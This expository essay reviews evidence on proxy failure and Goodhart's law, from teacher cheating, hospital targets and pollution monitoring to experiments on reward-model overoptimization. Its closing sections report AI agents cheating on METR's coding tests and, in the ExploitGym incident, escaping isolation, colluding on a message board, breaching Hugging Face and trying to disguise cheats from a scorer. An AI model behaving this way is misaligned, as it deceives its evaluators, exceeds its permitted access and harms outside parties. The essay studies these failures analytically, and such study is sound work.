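The most direct evidence comes from spring 2002, when Chicago let Jacob and Levitt retest more than 100 classes a few weeks after the official exam, under conditions that ruled out cheating by teachers. They chose most of these classes using the official results. The table gives each group's average gain since the previous spring, in points on the test's standard scale.

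| Type of class | Reading, official | Reading, retest | Maths, official | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The average official gain across the city was 14.3 points in reading and 16.9 in maths. On the retest, the most suspicious classes lost more than half their reading gain, which left them with roughly a normal year's progress. Classes with large gains and no suspicious answers kept nearly all of their gains. Randomly chosen classes lost 2.3 points, so a small drop is not a sign of cheating.

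A district that rewarded the largest official reading gains would have chosen the most suspicious classes, whose pupils had learned much less than those in honest classes with large gains. The cheating in the second row may have been more harmful. Those pupils had made only about half the normal progress, but their official scores looked ordinary, so nobody would have known that they needed help.

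The retest separates false scores from real learning in the tested subjects, but it cannot show what teachers neglected in order to produce that learning. Jacob and Levitt cite other studies in which schools shifted effort away from untested areas, placed more pupils in special education and suspended disruptive pupils during tests. They also cite several studies suggesting that test-based accountability can raise achievement.

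English hospitals provide better evidence that a target can work. Their star ratings included limits on how long patients waited for planned admission. By March 2003, hospitals in England reported almost no patients waiting more than 12 months. The figures were 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, which had the same type of publicly funded health service but no star ratings or direct sanctions.

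Emergency departments also improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours there fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004, although more people were using them. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 percent of patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said they had. That was still up from 69 percent two years earlier.

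The methods that hospitals used for the four-hour target show why the categories are hard to separate:

- Some brought in extra staff while performance was being measured, which helped patients but only for that period.
- Some cancelled operations during the same period, which took effort from other patients.
- Some kept patients in ambulances outside until the department could be sure of seeing them within four hours. The official wait was shorter, but the patient's was not, and the ambulance could not answer other calls.

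Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because no one audited the data systematically. They are right about the records but probably understate the case for a real gain. Auditors spot-checked 41 hospital organizations and found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. Such fraud seems too rare to explain why year-long waits disappeared in England but not in its neighbours. Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, had "no doubt" that the targets worked, because managers concentrated on waiting times, which fell sharply.

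The worst reported harm to patients came from moving effort to the measured task. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Clinical incident reports showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. New patients really were seen sooner, so an audit of the waiting times would have found nothing wrong. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this failure, and measuring the same task more accurately cannot prevent it.

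### What better monitoring did to the gap

Chinese cities offer a test of better monitoring, because the central government took control of air pollution data away from local officials in stages. City leaders' careers depended partly on environmental results, and for years their own staff had reported the readings. From about 2012 the government introduced automatic stations that sent in their data directly.

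Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from just before and after each station switched to automatic monitoring. According to the American Economic Association, they used news reports to find the exact switch dates for 654 stations in 123 cities. True pollution should not jump on the day a station switches, so any jump in the readings indicates how much the old readings had understated pollution.

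Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35 percent immediately after the stations switched to automatic readings, and stayed up. If the automatic readings were accurate, the stations had previously reported only about 74 percent of the true level. Under-reporting was greater in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after the switch, and Greenstone and colleagues concluded from this that false readings had left people with too little protection.

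Automation closed much of the gap, but it gave officials a reason to concentrate on the air near the monitors. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* used satellite data to study this. Pollution within 3 kilometres of a monitor fell 3.2 percent relative to unmonitored areas, but the effect across whole cities was small and not statistically significant, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025). The clean-up near monitors was stronger where leaders had better prospects of promotion and where cities had reduction targets, so this kind of gaming also grew with incentive pressure.

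Nobody falsified anything in these cases, and people near the monitors breathed slightly cleaner air, but the readings became a less reliable guide to air in the rest of the city. This distortion looks much smaller than the one automation removed (3.2 percent against 35 percent), although the two figures come from different methods and are not strictly comparable.

Officials could still tamper with the equipment. They sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an some stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government responded by hiring six private firms to run the stations. Cities did not choose or pay their firm, but they could still give it other business.

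Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that many cities did so. After the reform, the probability that a city had awarded a contract to the firm running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. The increase came from cities whose leaders would be 57 or younger at the next round of promotions. Leaders of 58 or older were too close to retirement to be promoted, and their cities showed no increase. This is good evidence that stakes mattered, since both groups had the same monitoring system.

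After a city signed such a contract, pollution readings from its stations fell, but satellite readings did not change. Officials also took fewer enforcement actions for air pollution against firms within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with firms 30 to 45 kilometres away. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion undid between 65 and 130 percent of the reform's benefit in cities with these contracts.

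The link from the contracts to false readings is less certain. The economist Lin Yang raises several doubts in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"* (2026). A city might hire the firm simply because it was already there and easy to work with. A city could also game the monitors without falsifying readings, by moving polluters a short distance from a station. The station's readings would fall, but the satellite average would stay the same because the satellite data have a resolution of about 10 kilometres.

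Collusion happened in at least one city. Yang describes how people in Linfen in 2018 blocked sampling inlets, blew air at them with electric fans and restarted equipment at night, which cut the readings by 30 to 50 percent. The police detained 16 people, including environmental officials and staff of the monitoring firm. Yang also argues that outsourcing may have helped even where cities colluded with the firms, because local staff could previously alter the readings for free, but now a city had to pay for a contract.

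Better monitoring also brought some real improvement. According to Yang's summary, Axbard and Deng estimate in *Informed Enforcement* that real-time monitors reduced fine-particle pollution by 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms per cubic metre because officials could direct enforcement better. This is a modest gain for cities where levels are typically several tens of micrograms. *Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources*, a study of a separate reform, found that moving environmental enforcement from county to city control could also reduce air pollution.

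Officials and firms elsewhere have used other gaps in monitoring. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 air monitors in the United States and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that seemed to shut down strategically. Zhao and Yuan (2026), in *Pollution in the Rain*, found that because the rules mainly cover dry weather, Chinese factories release untreated wastewater during heavy rain, which dilutes it.

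One remedy is to make the measurement harder to predict. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, suggests keeping metrics secret, choosing them at random or deciding on them afterwards, but warns that secrecy can make a system seem unfair. Testing air at randomly chosen sites, for example, would give a city less reason to clean only the air around its fixed stations.

### Human agents under moderate pressure

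Moderate pressure did not usually destroy the value of these targets. Mild stakes were enough to increase cheating in Chicago's weaker classes, which supports the sceptics' view that proxies start to fail early. But most classes showed no sign of serious cheating, and English patients waited less. The studies cover a limited range of pressure. Soviet managers, and Chinese officials during the Great Leap Forward, had more to fear, and some of them falsified their figures by far more.

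The researchers also did not observe what would happen if officials compared many more ways to raise the measure. Jacob and Levitt could detect cheating partly because much of it was crude. The quickest method is to fill in the same block of answers for many pupils, which leaves an obvious pattern. In their simulations, the detection method caught a little over 50 percent of naive cheats who raised the scores of half the class by six questions. Suppose a more careful cheat could check ten patterns of altered answers against the same method, each with an independent 50 percent chance of escaping notice. The chance that the method would flag all ten is about one in a thousand.

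About three bits of search would thus be enough to make the cheating almost invisible, even if the stakes stayed the same. A detector built on the tricks of people who search very little could miss most of what a stronger optimizer found. A retest under controlled conditions would still expose false scores, however cleverly the cheat chose the answers, unless the cheat could influence the retest too. Chinese cities apparently did something close to this when they hired the firms that ran their monitors.

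Motives also limit what one can infer from human agents. A teacher who refuses to alter answers will still refuse when offered more ways to do it. Many people are what Bevan and Hood call "honest triers", who share the goal and do not fiddle the data even when they could. Searching through more methods would matter most for people already willing to cheat, and for any optimizer that selects methods purely by their score. None of these studies can show how quickly the damage would grow as these agents searched more, because the officials chose how many methods to compare, and that number was small and unrecorded.

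## Experiments that hold the proxy fixed and strengthen the optimizer

A researcher can control how hard a computer program searches, but not how many tricks a factory manager or a teacher considers. Several experiments keep a flawed proxy fixed, strengthen the optimizer and record how well the goal is met.

### Stigler's diet and Dantzig's

The oldest comparison begins with *The Cost of Subsistence* (1945), in which the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest diet that supplied the calories, protein, minerals and vitamins nutritionists considered adequate. He knew of no exact method, so he invented a shortcut and arrived at a diet that cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. He gave reasons to think that no adequate diet could be much cheaper, but did not claim that his was the cheapest possible.

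Two years later the mathematician George Dantzig had an exact method to test, the simplex method. It solves a linear programme by starting at one corner of the set of feasible plans and moving to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better. In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) recalls that Jack Laderman of the US National Bureau of Standards tried it on Stigler's data, which gave 9 equations in 77 unknowns. Nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days on the problem. The cheapest diet cost $39.69, 24 cents (0.6 percent) less than Stigler's.

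The stronger method changed little because Stigler had already come within 0.6 percent of the lowest possible cost, so no search could have improved the proxy by more than that. Cost was also almost exactly what Stigler wanted to know, which left little discrepancy between proxy and goal to exploit. The remaining discrepancy came mostly from the data. For example, Stigler had pointed out that 100 grams of apple can contain from 2.0 to 20.8 units of vitamin C, depending on the variety.

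For the goal of a diet that people would enjoy, however, cost was a bad proxy from the start. The approximate and exact solutions both relied heavily on flour, cabbage, spinach and dried beans, and they were about equally bad. This fits the sceptics' view that proxies fail early.

Dantzig planned his second diet in the early 1950s, after his doctor told him to lose weight. He wrote a linear programme that covered more than 500 foods and allowed at most 1,500 calories a day. He wanted to feel as full as possible, so the programme maximized a proxy for fullness, the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. An IBM 701 computer returned a menu that was slightly odd but conceivable, except for 500 gallons of vinegar.

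Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so its entire weight counted as filling. He removed vinegar from the list, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. His doctor explained that the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. After Dantzig limited the cubes to three a day, the menu included two pounds of bran, and after he limited the bran, it included two pounds of molasses. Finally his wife Anne took some ideas from the menus and put him on a diet of her own, on which he lost 22 pounds.

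A linear programme assumes that every extra gallon adds as much fullness as the last, so one wrong entry among 500 could determine almost the whole menu. Suppose bread supplies a quarter of a gram of dry weight per calorie, so that 1,500 calories of bread provide 375 grams. If vinegar is wrongly listed as having a kilogram of dry matter and one calorie per litre, the same 1,500 calories allow 1,500 litres, or about 400 gallons, which count as 1.5 million grams. The best solution is then almost entirely vinegar. Stigler's objective did not reward extra food in this way, because every extra pound raised the cost he was trying to minimize.

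The two diets therefore differ mainly in the objective and the data. Nobody ran a weaker solver on Dantzig's programme, so we can't tell how much of the absurdity came from the strength of the search. A weaker search would probably have done better, though. A cook who picked ten of the 500 foods without looking at the fullness figures would have included vinegar about 2 percent of the time, and would have used only a little of it.

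### Overoptimizing a learned reward

Machine-learning researchers can repeat this kind of comparison thousands of times. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimization, which means raising the proxy past the point where the goal begins to fall. They worked at OpenAI with language models from the GPT-3 family, which are now several generations old.

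Gao and colleagues used an artificial goal because human judgements cost too much to collect in the numbers they needed. They replaced people with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which answer it would prefer. The gold model's score was the goal, G, and a smaller model's score was the proxy, M.

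They then optimized the proxy in two ways. One was best-of-n selection. The other was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system step by step towards answers that score higher. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, and a simple curve fitted each:

- For best-of-n selection, R = d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

Here R is the gain in gold score over the starting system, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from it. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains erode. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at which it peaks.

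These declines are slow relative to the number of candidates. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, choosing the best of 8 answers improves the gold score by 0.86. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers, is still 1.16 with 60,000, and would disappear only at about 200 billion. On such a curve, a planning office that compares eight plans would still benefit from comparing more.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether results from weaker optimization could predict the effects of stronger optimization. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then ran the experiment up to 60,000 (from about 10 to 16 bits of search), and the formula held. This counts against the claim that proxies break without warning. However, they could read the gold score at every point, while a developer would have to pay people to judge the answers.

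Independent, normally distributed errors could not have produced these curves, because the goal would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal failure. For example, a reward model might learn from its training data that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. In other experiments, the researchers had seen trained systems write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

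Larger reward models were harder to overoptimize, as β fell smoothly with size. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons substantially improved the gold score, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

A larger language model did not overoptimize more. Gao and colleagues optimized language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This result does not support the idea that a more capable model automatically makes a fixed proxy fail worse. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and a larger model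 that takes the same training steps is not necessarily searching harder.

KL divergence was a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n selection, because reinforcement learning needed far more divergence to reach the same result, whether good or bad. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

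In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the set-up with newer and larger models to find out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then selected the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

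The highest gold score that each proxy could deliver grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M here is the number of comparisons. This is very slow growth. They also derived a theoretical limit, in which the gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

In this formula, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further search cannot raise the limit. Each doubling of the data then supports at most about one more bit of optimization. If p is 1, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 37 percent.

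The experiments are stronger evidence for slow growth than for this exact formula. With the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak scores, barely more than the 99.0 percent explained by log M itself. The square-root form fit better than log M with the larger proxies. The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

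The theorem limits how much the search can help, but does not imply that performance on the goal will fall. In this model, extra search is mostly wasted when the proxy was trained on little data. A developer who can afford a thousand times more computing but only twice as many human judgements would gain little from the extra computing.

### Abrupt shifts in more capable agents

Performance on the true objective sometimes drops abruptly as the optimizer gets stronger. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine wrong proxies across four simulations and trained agents of different sizes on each. The largest agents had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

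| Simulation | How the proxy differed from the true reward | True reward as agents grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Did not fall |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Fell abruptly |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | Did not fall |
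| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Fell abruptly |
| Video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | Did not fall |
| Video game | Added penalty for shooting | Did not fall |
| Blood glucose | Health risk instead of cost to the patient | Fell without an abrupt shift |

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway from a side road. Its proxy was the average speed of all the cars, and the true goal was a short average commute. Small agents slowed the highway traffic slightly and merged. Larger agents stopped their cars on the side road and never merged, so that the highway traffic could keep moving.

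A small gain in the proxy can accompany a large loss in the goal here. Suppose 20 highway cars travel at 30 metres per second while another car waits to merge. If it merges, they slow to 28 and it travels at 25, so the average speed of all 21 cars falls from 28.6 to 27.9. Blocking the car keeps the proxy less than 3 percent higher but prevents its passengers from ever getting home.

The shift is abrupt because an agent either merges or doesn't. An agent too small to learn the blocking strategy shows no sign of it. Pan and colleagues conclude that extending a visible trend is not enough to catch every failure of this kind, which is the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found for reward models. The difference may arise because a traffic agent applies one strategy everywhere, while a gold score averages over many prompts and answers. Sudden changes in individual answers can therefore add up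 to a smooth curve, just as individual teachers' decisions to cheat can add up to a smooth rate for a whole district.

The sharpness of these shifts is uncertain. In a later part of the same study, Pan and colleagues judged between 10 and 23 trained agents per proxy for the traffic and epidemic simulations. With so few agents, a steep but continuous change between two neighbouring sizes can look like a sudden jump. The study also measured size in parameters, so nobody knows how many extra bits of search separated an agent that merged from one that blocked the road.

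Training agents for longer revealed a proxy failure that making them larger did not. In the video game Riverraid, where the player flies a plane over a river, Pan and colleagues used a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement. Larger agents did no worse on the true reward, but when an agent trained for longer, its true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell. If the true reward doesn't fall as agents get stronger in one way, that is therefore weak evidence that the proxy is safe.

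Some agents lost true reward without gaining proxy reward. When Pan and colleagues gave a traffic agent finer control over its acceleration, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. More accurate testing in the epidemic simulation had a similar but smaller effect. Monitoring only the proxy would not have revealed the decline in either case.

The other video-game proxy shows that a wrong proxy can also work well. It rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, whereas the true goal was the ordinary game score. Larger agents flew more skilfully and survived longer, which earned them points for passing checkpoints. A few agents instead found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where nothing could shoot it down.

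Most of the proxies that failed had seemed reasonable beforehand. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of an agent and usually found it strongly positive, even for agents that had gone wrong. The correlation was negative only in the case that replaced commuting time with average speed. As in the mathematical examples, a high correlation among ordinary outcomes did not guarantee that the outcome with the highest proxy score would be good.

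### How often the true reward falls

Nine hand-made proxies cannot show how common these failures are. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues generated proxies at random in small simulated worlds, such as grids where an agent walks towards an exit. Each proxy blended the true reward with a second random reward, so some nearly matched the true reward and others were almost unrelated to it. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 tests, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimization got stronger.

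This percentage depends on how Karwowski and colleagues mixed the proxies, and real developers do not choose reward functions at random. Still, the experiment shows that the true reward can rise and then fall without human cunning or a language model, and that an imperfect proxy often causes no such fall, even under the strongest optimization.

Their explanation uses the same mathematics as the diet problem. They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The possible sets of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and both rewards are weighted sums of those frequencies, so finding the best behaviour is a linear programme. An agent that increases the proxy reward as fast as possible moves in a straight line until it hits a face, then turns to follow it. The true reward can start to fall at any of these turns.

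A small example has one such turn. An agent can divide up to 10 hours between two tasks. The goal is x + 2y and the proxy is 3x + y, where x and y are the hours spent on each task. Starting from no work, the direct route adds three hours of x for every hour of y, and both the proxy and the goal rise. The hours run out at x = 7.5 and y = 2.5, where the proxy is 25 and the goal is 12.5. After that, the agent can raise the proxy only by moving hours from y to x. It ends with x = 10, where the proxy is 30 and the goal has fallen to 10.

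The proxy rises more slowly after the turn, and Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown as a warning. Their rule requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, treated as directions. The agent stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below the steepest possible gain times the sine of that angle. In the example the angle is 45 degrees, which puts the threshold at 71 percent of the steepest gain. The gain drops to 45 percent of the steepest at the turn, so the agent stops there and keeps a goal value of 12.5.

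In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward but lost an average of between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the size and type of the simulated world. This happens because the rule stops as soon as any possible true reward within the permitted angle could fall, even though most would still be rising. If the proxy in the example had been exactly right, stopping at the turn would have given up 5 of a possible 30 points.

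A developer therefore needs only the proxy and a reliable limit on how wrong it is to find a safe stopping point. If the angle between the proxy and the true objective is larger than that limit, stopping there may do no better than optimizing the proxy without stopping. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgements, but either estimate could be wrong in an unfamiliar setting.

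### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random text fragments and also gave Starling 16,000 sequences written by a language model.

The smaller model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the written sequences looked approximately normal, so their tails were light. Starling's scores on random text were harder to classify because one plot contained an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail, while another test was consistent with a light one. The written sequences are more relevant because developers don't start training from a system that produces random text.

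Samples of this size reveal little about errors rarer than about one in 10,000, so Kwa and colleagues also used an algorithm that searches directly for text with a high score. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the language model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A system that produced this text 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaved normally would diverge from the original by 13.35 nats, about as much as picking the best of 1.7 million answers, yet its average score would rise by only about 0.02. A heavy tail would make it possible to raise the average score a lot with little divergence. The search found no way to do this, although a better search might.

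These measurements cover only the proxy's scores, so they don't show whether large discrepancies tend to occur in bad answers. If the reward models used by Gao and colleagues also had light tails, which nobody has established, such a tendency is a likely reason their gold scores fell.

The tail of the goal's distribution also matters. Aouad and colleagues examined gold scores for four prompts, with 8,192 answers each, and every distribution had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. If that is typical, excellent answers are somewhat rarer than a normal distribution implies, so a strong search has fewer to find.

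### Tests of mitigations

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given divergence, a system trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without it, but its gold score was not measurably higher. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A penalty can also measure the wrong kind of change. According to Kwa and colleagues, Cassidy Laidlaw and co-authors showed that penalizing changes in an agent's actions can be ineffective, and proposed penalizing changes in how often the agent visits each situation instead. For example, an agent might take a different door at the first of 1,000 steps and then follow its old habits. Its actions would hardly change on average, but every situation it meets afterwards may be new. The proposed penalty would register that difference. Kwa and colleagues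 add that if the penalty still uses KL divergence, a heavy-tailed reward can make it fail in the same way.

Another approach is to train several reward models and trust a score only when they agree. Aouad and colleagues cite work suggesting that this reduces overoptimization, including *Helping or Herding?*, a 2023 study by Jacob Eisenstein and co-authors. According to its subtitle, such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", which is scoring well by means that the designers did not intend. An ensemble cannot correct an error that all its members share, and models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some. Aouad and colleagues note that the same rise and fall also appears in methods that use no separate reward model and train a system directly on people's preferences.

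Collecting fresh human judgements during training should help more, because it corrects the reward model in the region the system has moved into. Gao and colleagues calculated from their fitted curve for reinforcement learning that dividing training into k equal stages, and retraining the reward model before each one, would raise the final gold score by βd log k. With β = 0.2 and d = 5, four stages would add about 1.4. They did not run this experiment, and they assumed that α and β stay the same from one stage to the next.

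Pan and colleagues tested whether a detector could recognize an agent that had gone wrong without seeing its true reward. The detector compared the agent's behaviour with that of a smaller, trusted agent in the same situations. One version rated a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one 89 percent of the time in a traffic simulation, but only 45 percent of the time in the epidemic simulation, which is worse than guessing. Each detector they reported in detail did poorly on at least one task. A detector that looks for unusual behaviour also has trouble telling a harmful strategy from a new and better one. Pan and colleagues add that agents trained against a detector may learn to evade it.

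### What the simulated goals leave out

All these machine-learning experiments need a true goal that a computer can calculate, and any such goal is itself a simplification. Gao and colleagues note that their gold model stands in for human judgements, which can differ from what people really want. They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it had grasped a ball. If an answer similarly only looks good but the gold model scores it highly, the experiment records an improvement. The measured curves therefore miss any failure that the proxy and the gold model share, and performance on the real goal could begin to fall well before the gold score does.

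In the simulations by Pan and colleagues, what counts as a failure depends on the goal the researchers chose. Larger agents in the epidemic simulation imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. This counted as a failure because the true reward included the political damage from acting before the public could see a threat. In the glucose simulation, larger agents reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, so they failed a patient who needed the cheapest treatment. Many people would prefer the larger agents' behaviour in both cases, whereas the blocked highway junction is a much clearer example of harm.

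The experiments with language models also have nothing like a whale population that shrinks as it is hunted. The gold model scores each answer separately, so one answer can't use up anything that a later answer needs. The experiments are therefore useful for studying search strength alone, but they can't show how it combines with the scale at which a system can act. A system that finds a slightly better way to raise its score and can apply it across a whole economy might do far more damage than the gentle decline in a gold score suggests.

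The language models that Gao and colleagues trained did not try to manipulate their reward models either. The researchers did not expect them to, because they considered these models too weak for adversarial strategies. They warned that their curves might not hold for systems capable of such strategies.

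## Proxy failure in frontier AI systems

By 2026, the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, could manipulate their own scoring. These models often work as agents, using software tools over many steps, and some used those tools to cheat on tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) lists such cheating among the risks that it and other evaluators have found.

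### Three estimates of one model's ability

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The model was tested on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). METR reports the result as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model itself can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

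METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
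|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The scoring rule matters this much because a model that cheats often leaves few honest attempts to judge it by. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 percent if evaluators count cheating as failure, 60 percent if they discard the cheating attempts, and 80 percent if they count cheating as success. The first rate suggests a time horizon below 40 hours, while the other two suggest one above it.

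None of these ways of scoring cheating measures the model's real ability. Counting cheating as failure understates that ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success overstates it. Discarding the attempts would be fair only if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and could not solve. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, discarding mostly removes tasks it would have failed and makes the model look better than it is. Discarding also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

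The pass rate on this test is a proxy for the ability to do long software tasks. All three treatments would give the same result for a model that never cheated. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the results differ by a factor of at least 24, and an evaluator who had not looked for cheating would have reported the highest. METR considers none of the three robust, so it had to rely on other proxies, namely benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend. From these, it judged that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of competing models.

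### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a particular security flaw in a target program to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it intended to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. Some agents got past this isolation and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

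OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

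Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete properly. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so hundreds of agents worked for days on ways to make a cheat look legitimate. As part of this work, the agents attacked Hugging Face, where they hoped to find clues about how the scorer worked.

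According to the full text of the investigation, published by METR (2026), OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents broke into another company largely to defeat such a check, so they were optimizing an imagined score that was stricter than the real one.

OpenAI gives a different motive, saying that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn how the scorer worked, though some wanted solutions to specific tasks. His account of the main motive seems more plausible, since many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

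However, the evidence for it is weaker than a review of about 1,300 transcripts might suggest. Most transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, and these agents made errors and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect what drives its behaviour. After similar incidents, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concluded that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

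Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to give the others information about the scorer, so the agents were not all simply maximizing their own scores. Large-scale fraud in Riazan relied on officials who had protected each other for years, whereas the ExploitGym agents, about 95 percent of which ran on the same internal research model, began cooperating within hours. A separate Anthropic study found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. It is less clear how much cooperation helped the ExploitGym agents. They achieved things that a single agent probably could not have, but METR writes that they never found a general way past the scorer during the period studied.

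As in Riazan, people in authority had evidence of the problem before the worst damage. OpenAI's report describes agents in training leaving each other messages through the same internal service in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that it did not need to be stopped. In early July, agents overloaded the service until it failed. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day before the new message board appeared. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs.

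### Which Goodhart effect was it?

Adversarial Goodhart is the closest match, because the AI agents studied the scorer and tried to deceive it. But the term describes an adversary with its own aims. Soviet managers wanted money and promotion before anyone gave them a target, whereas these models apparently got much of their tendency to pursue a score from training.

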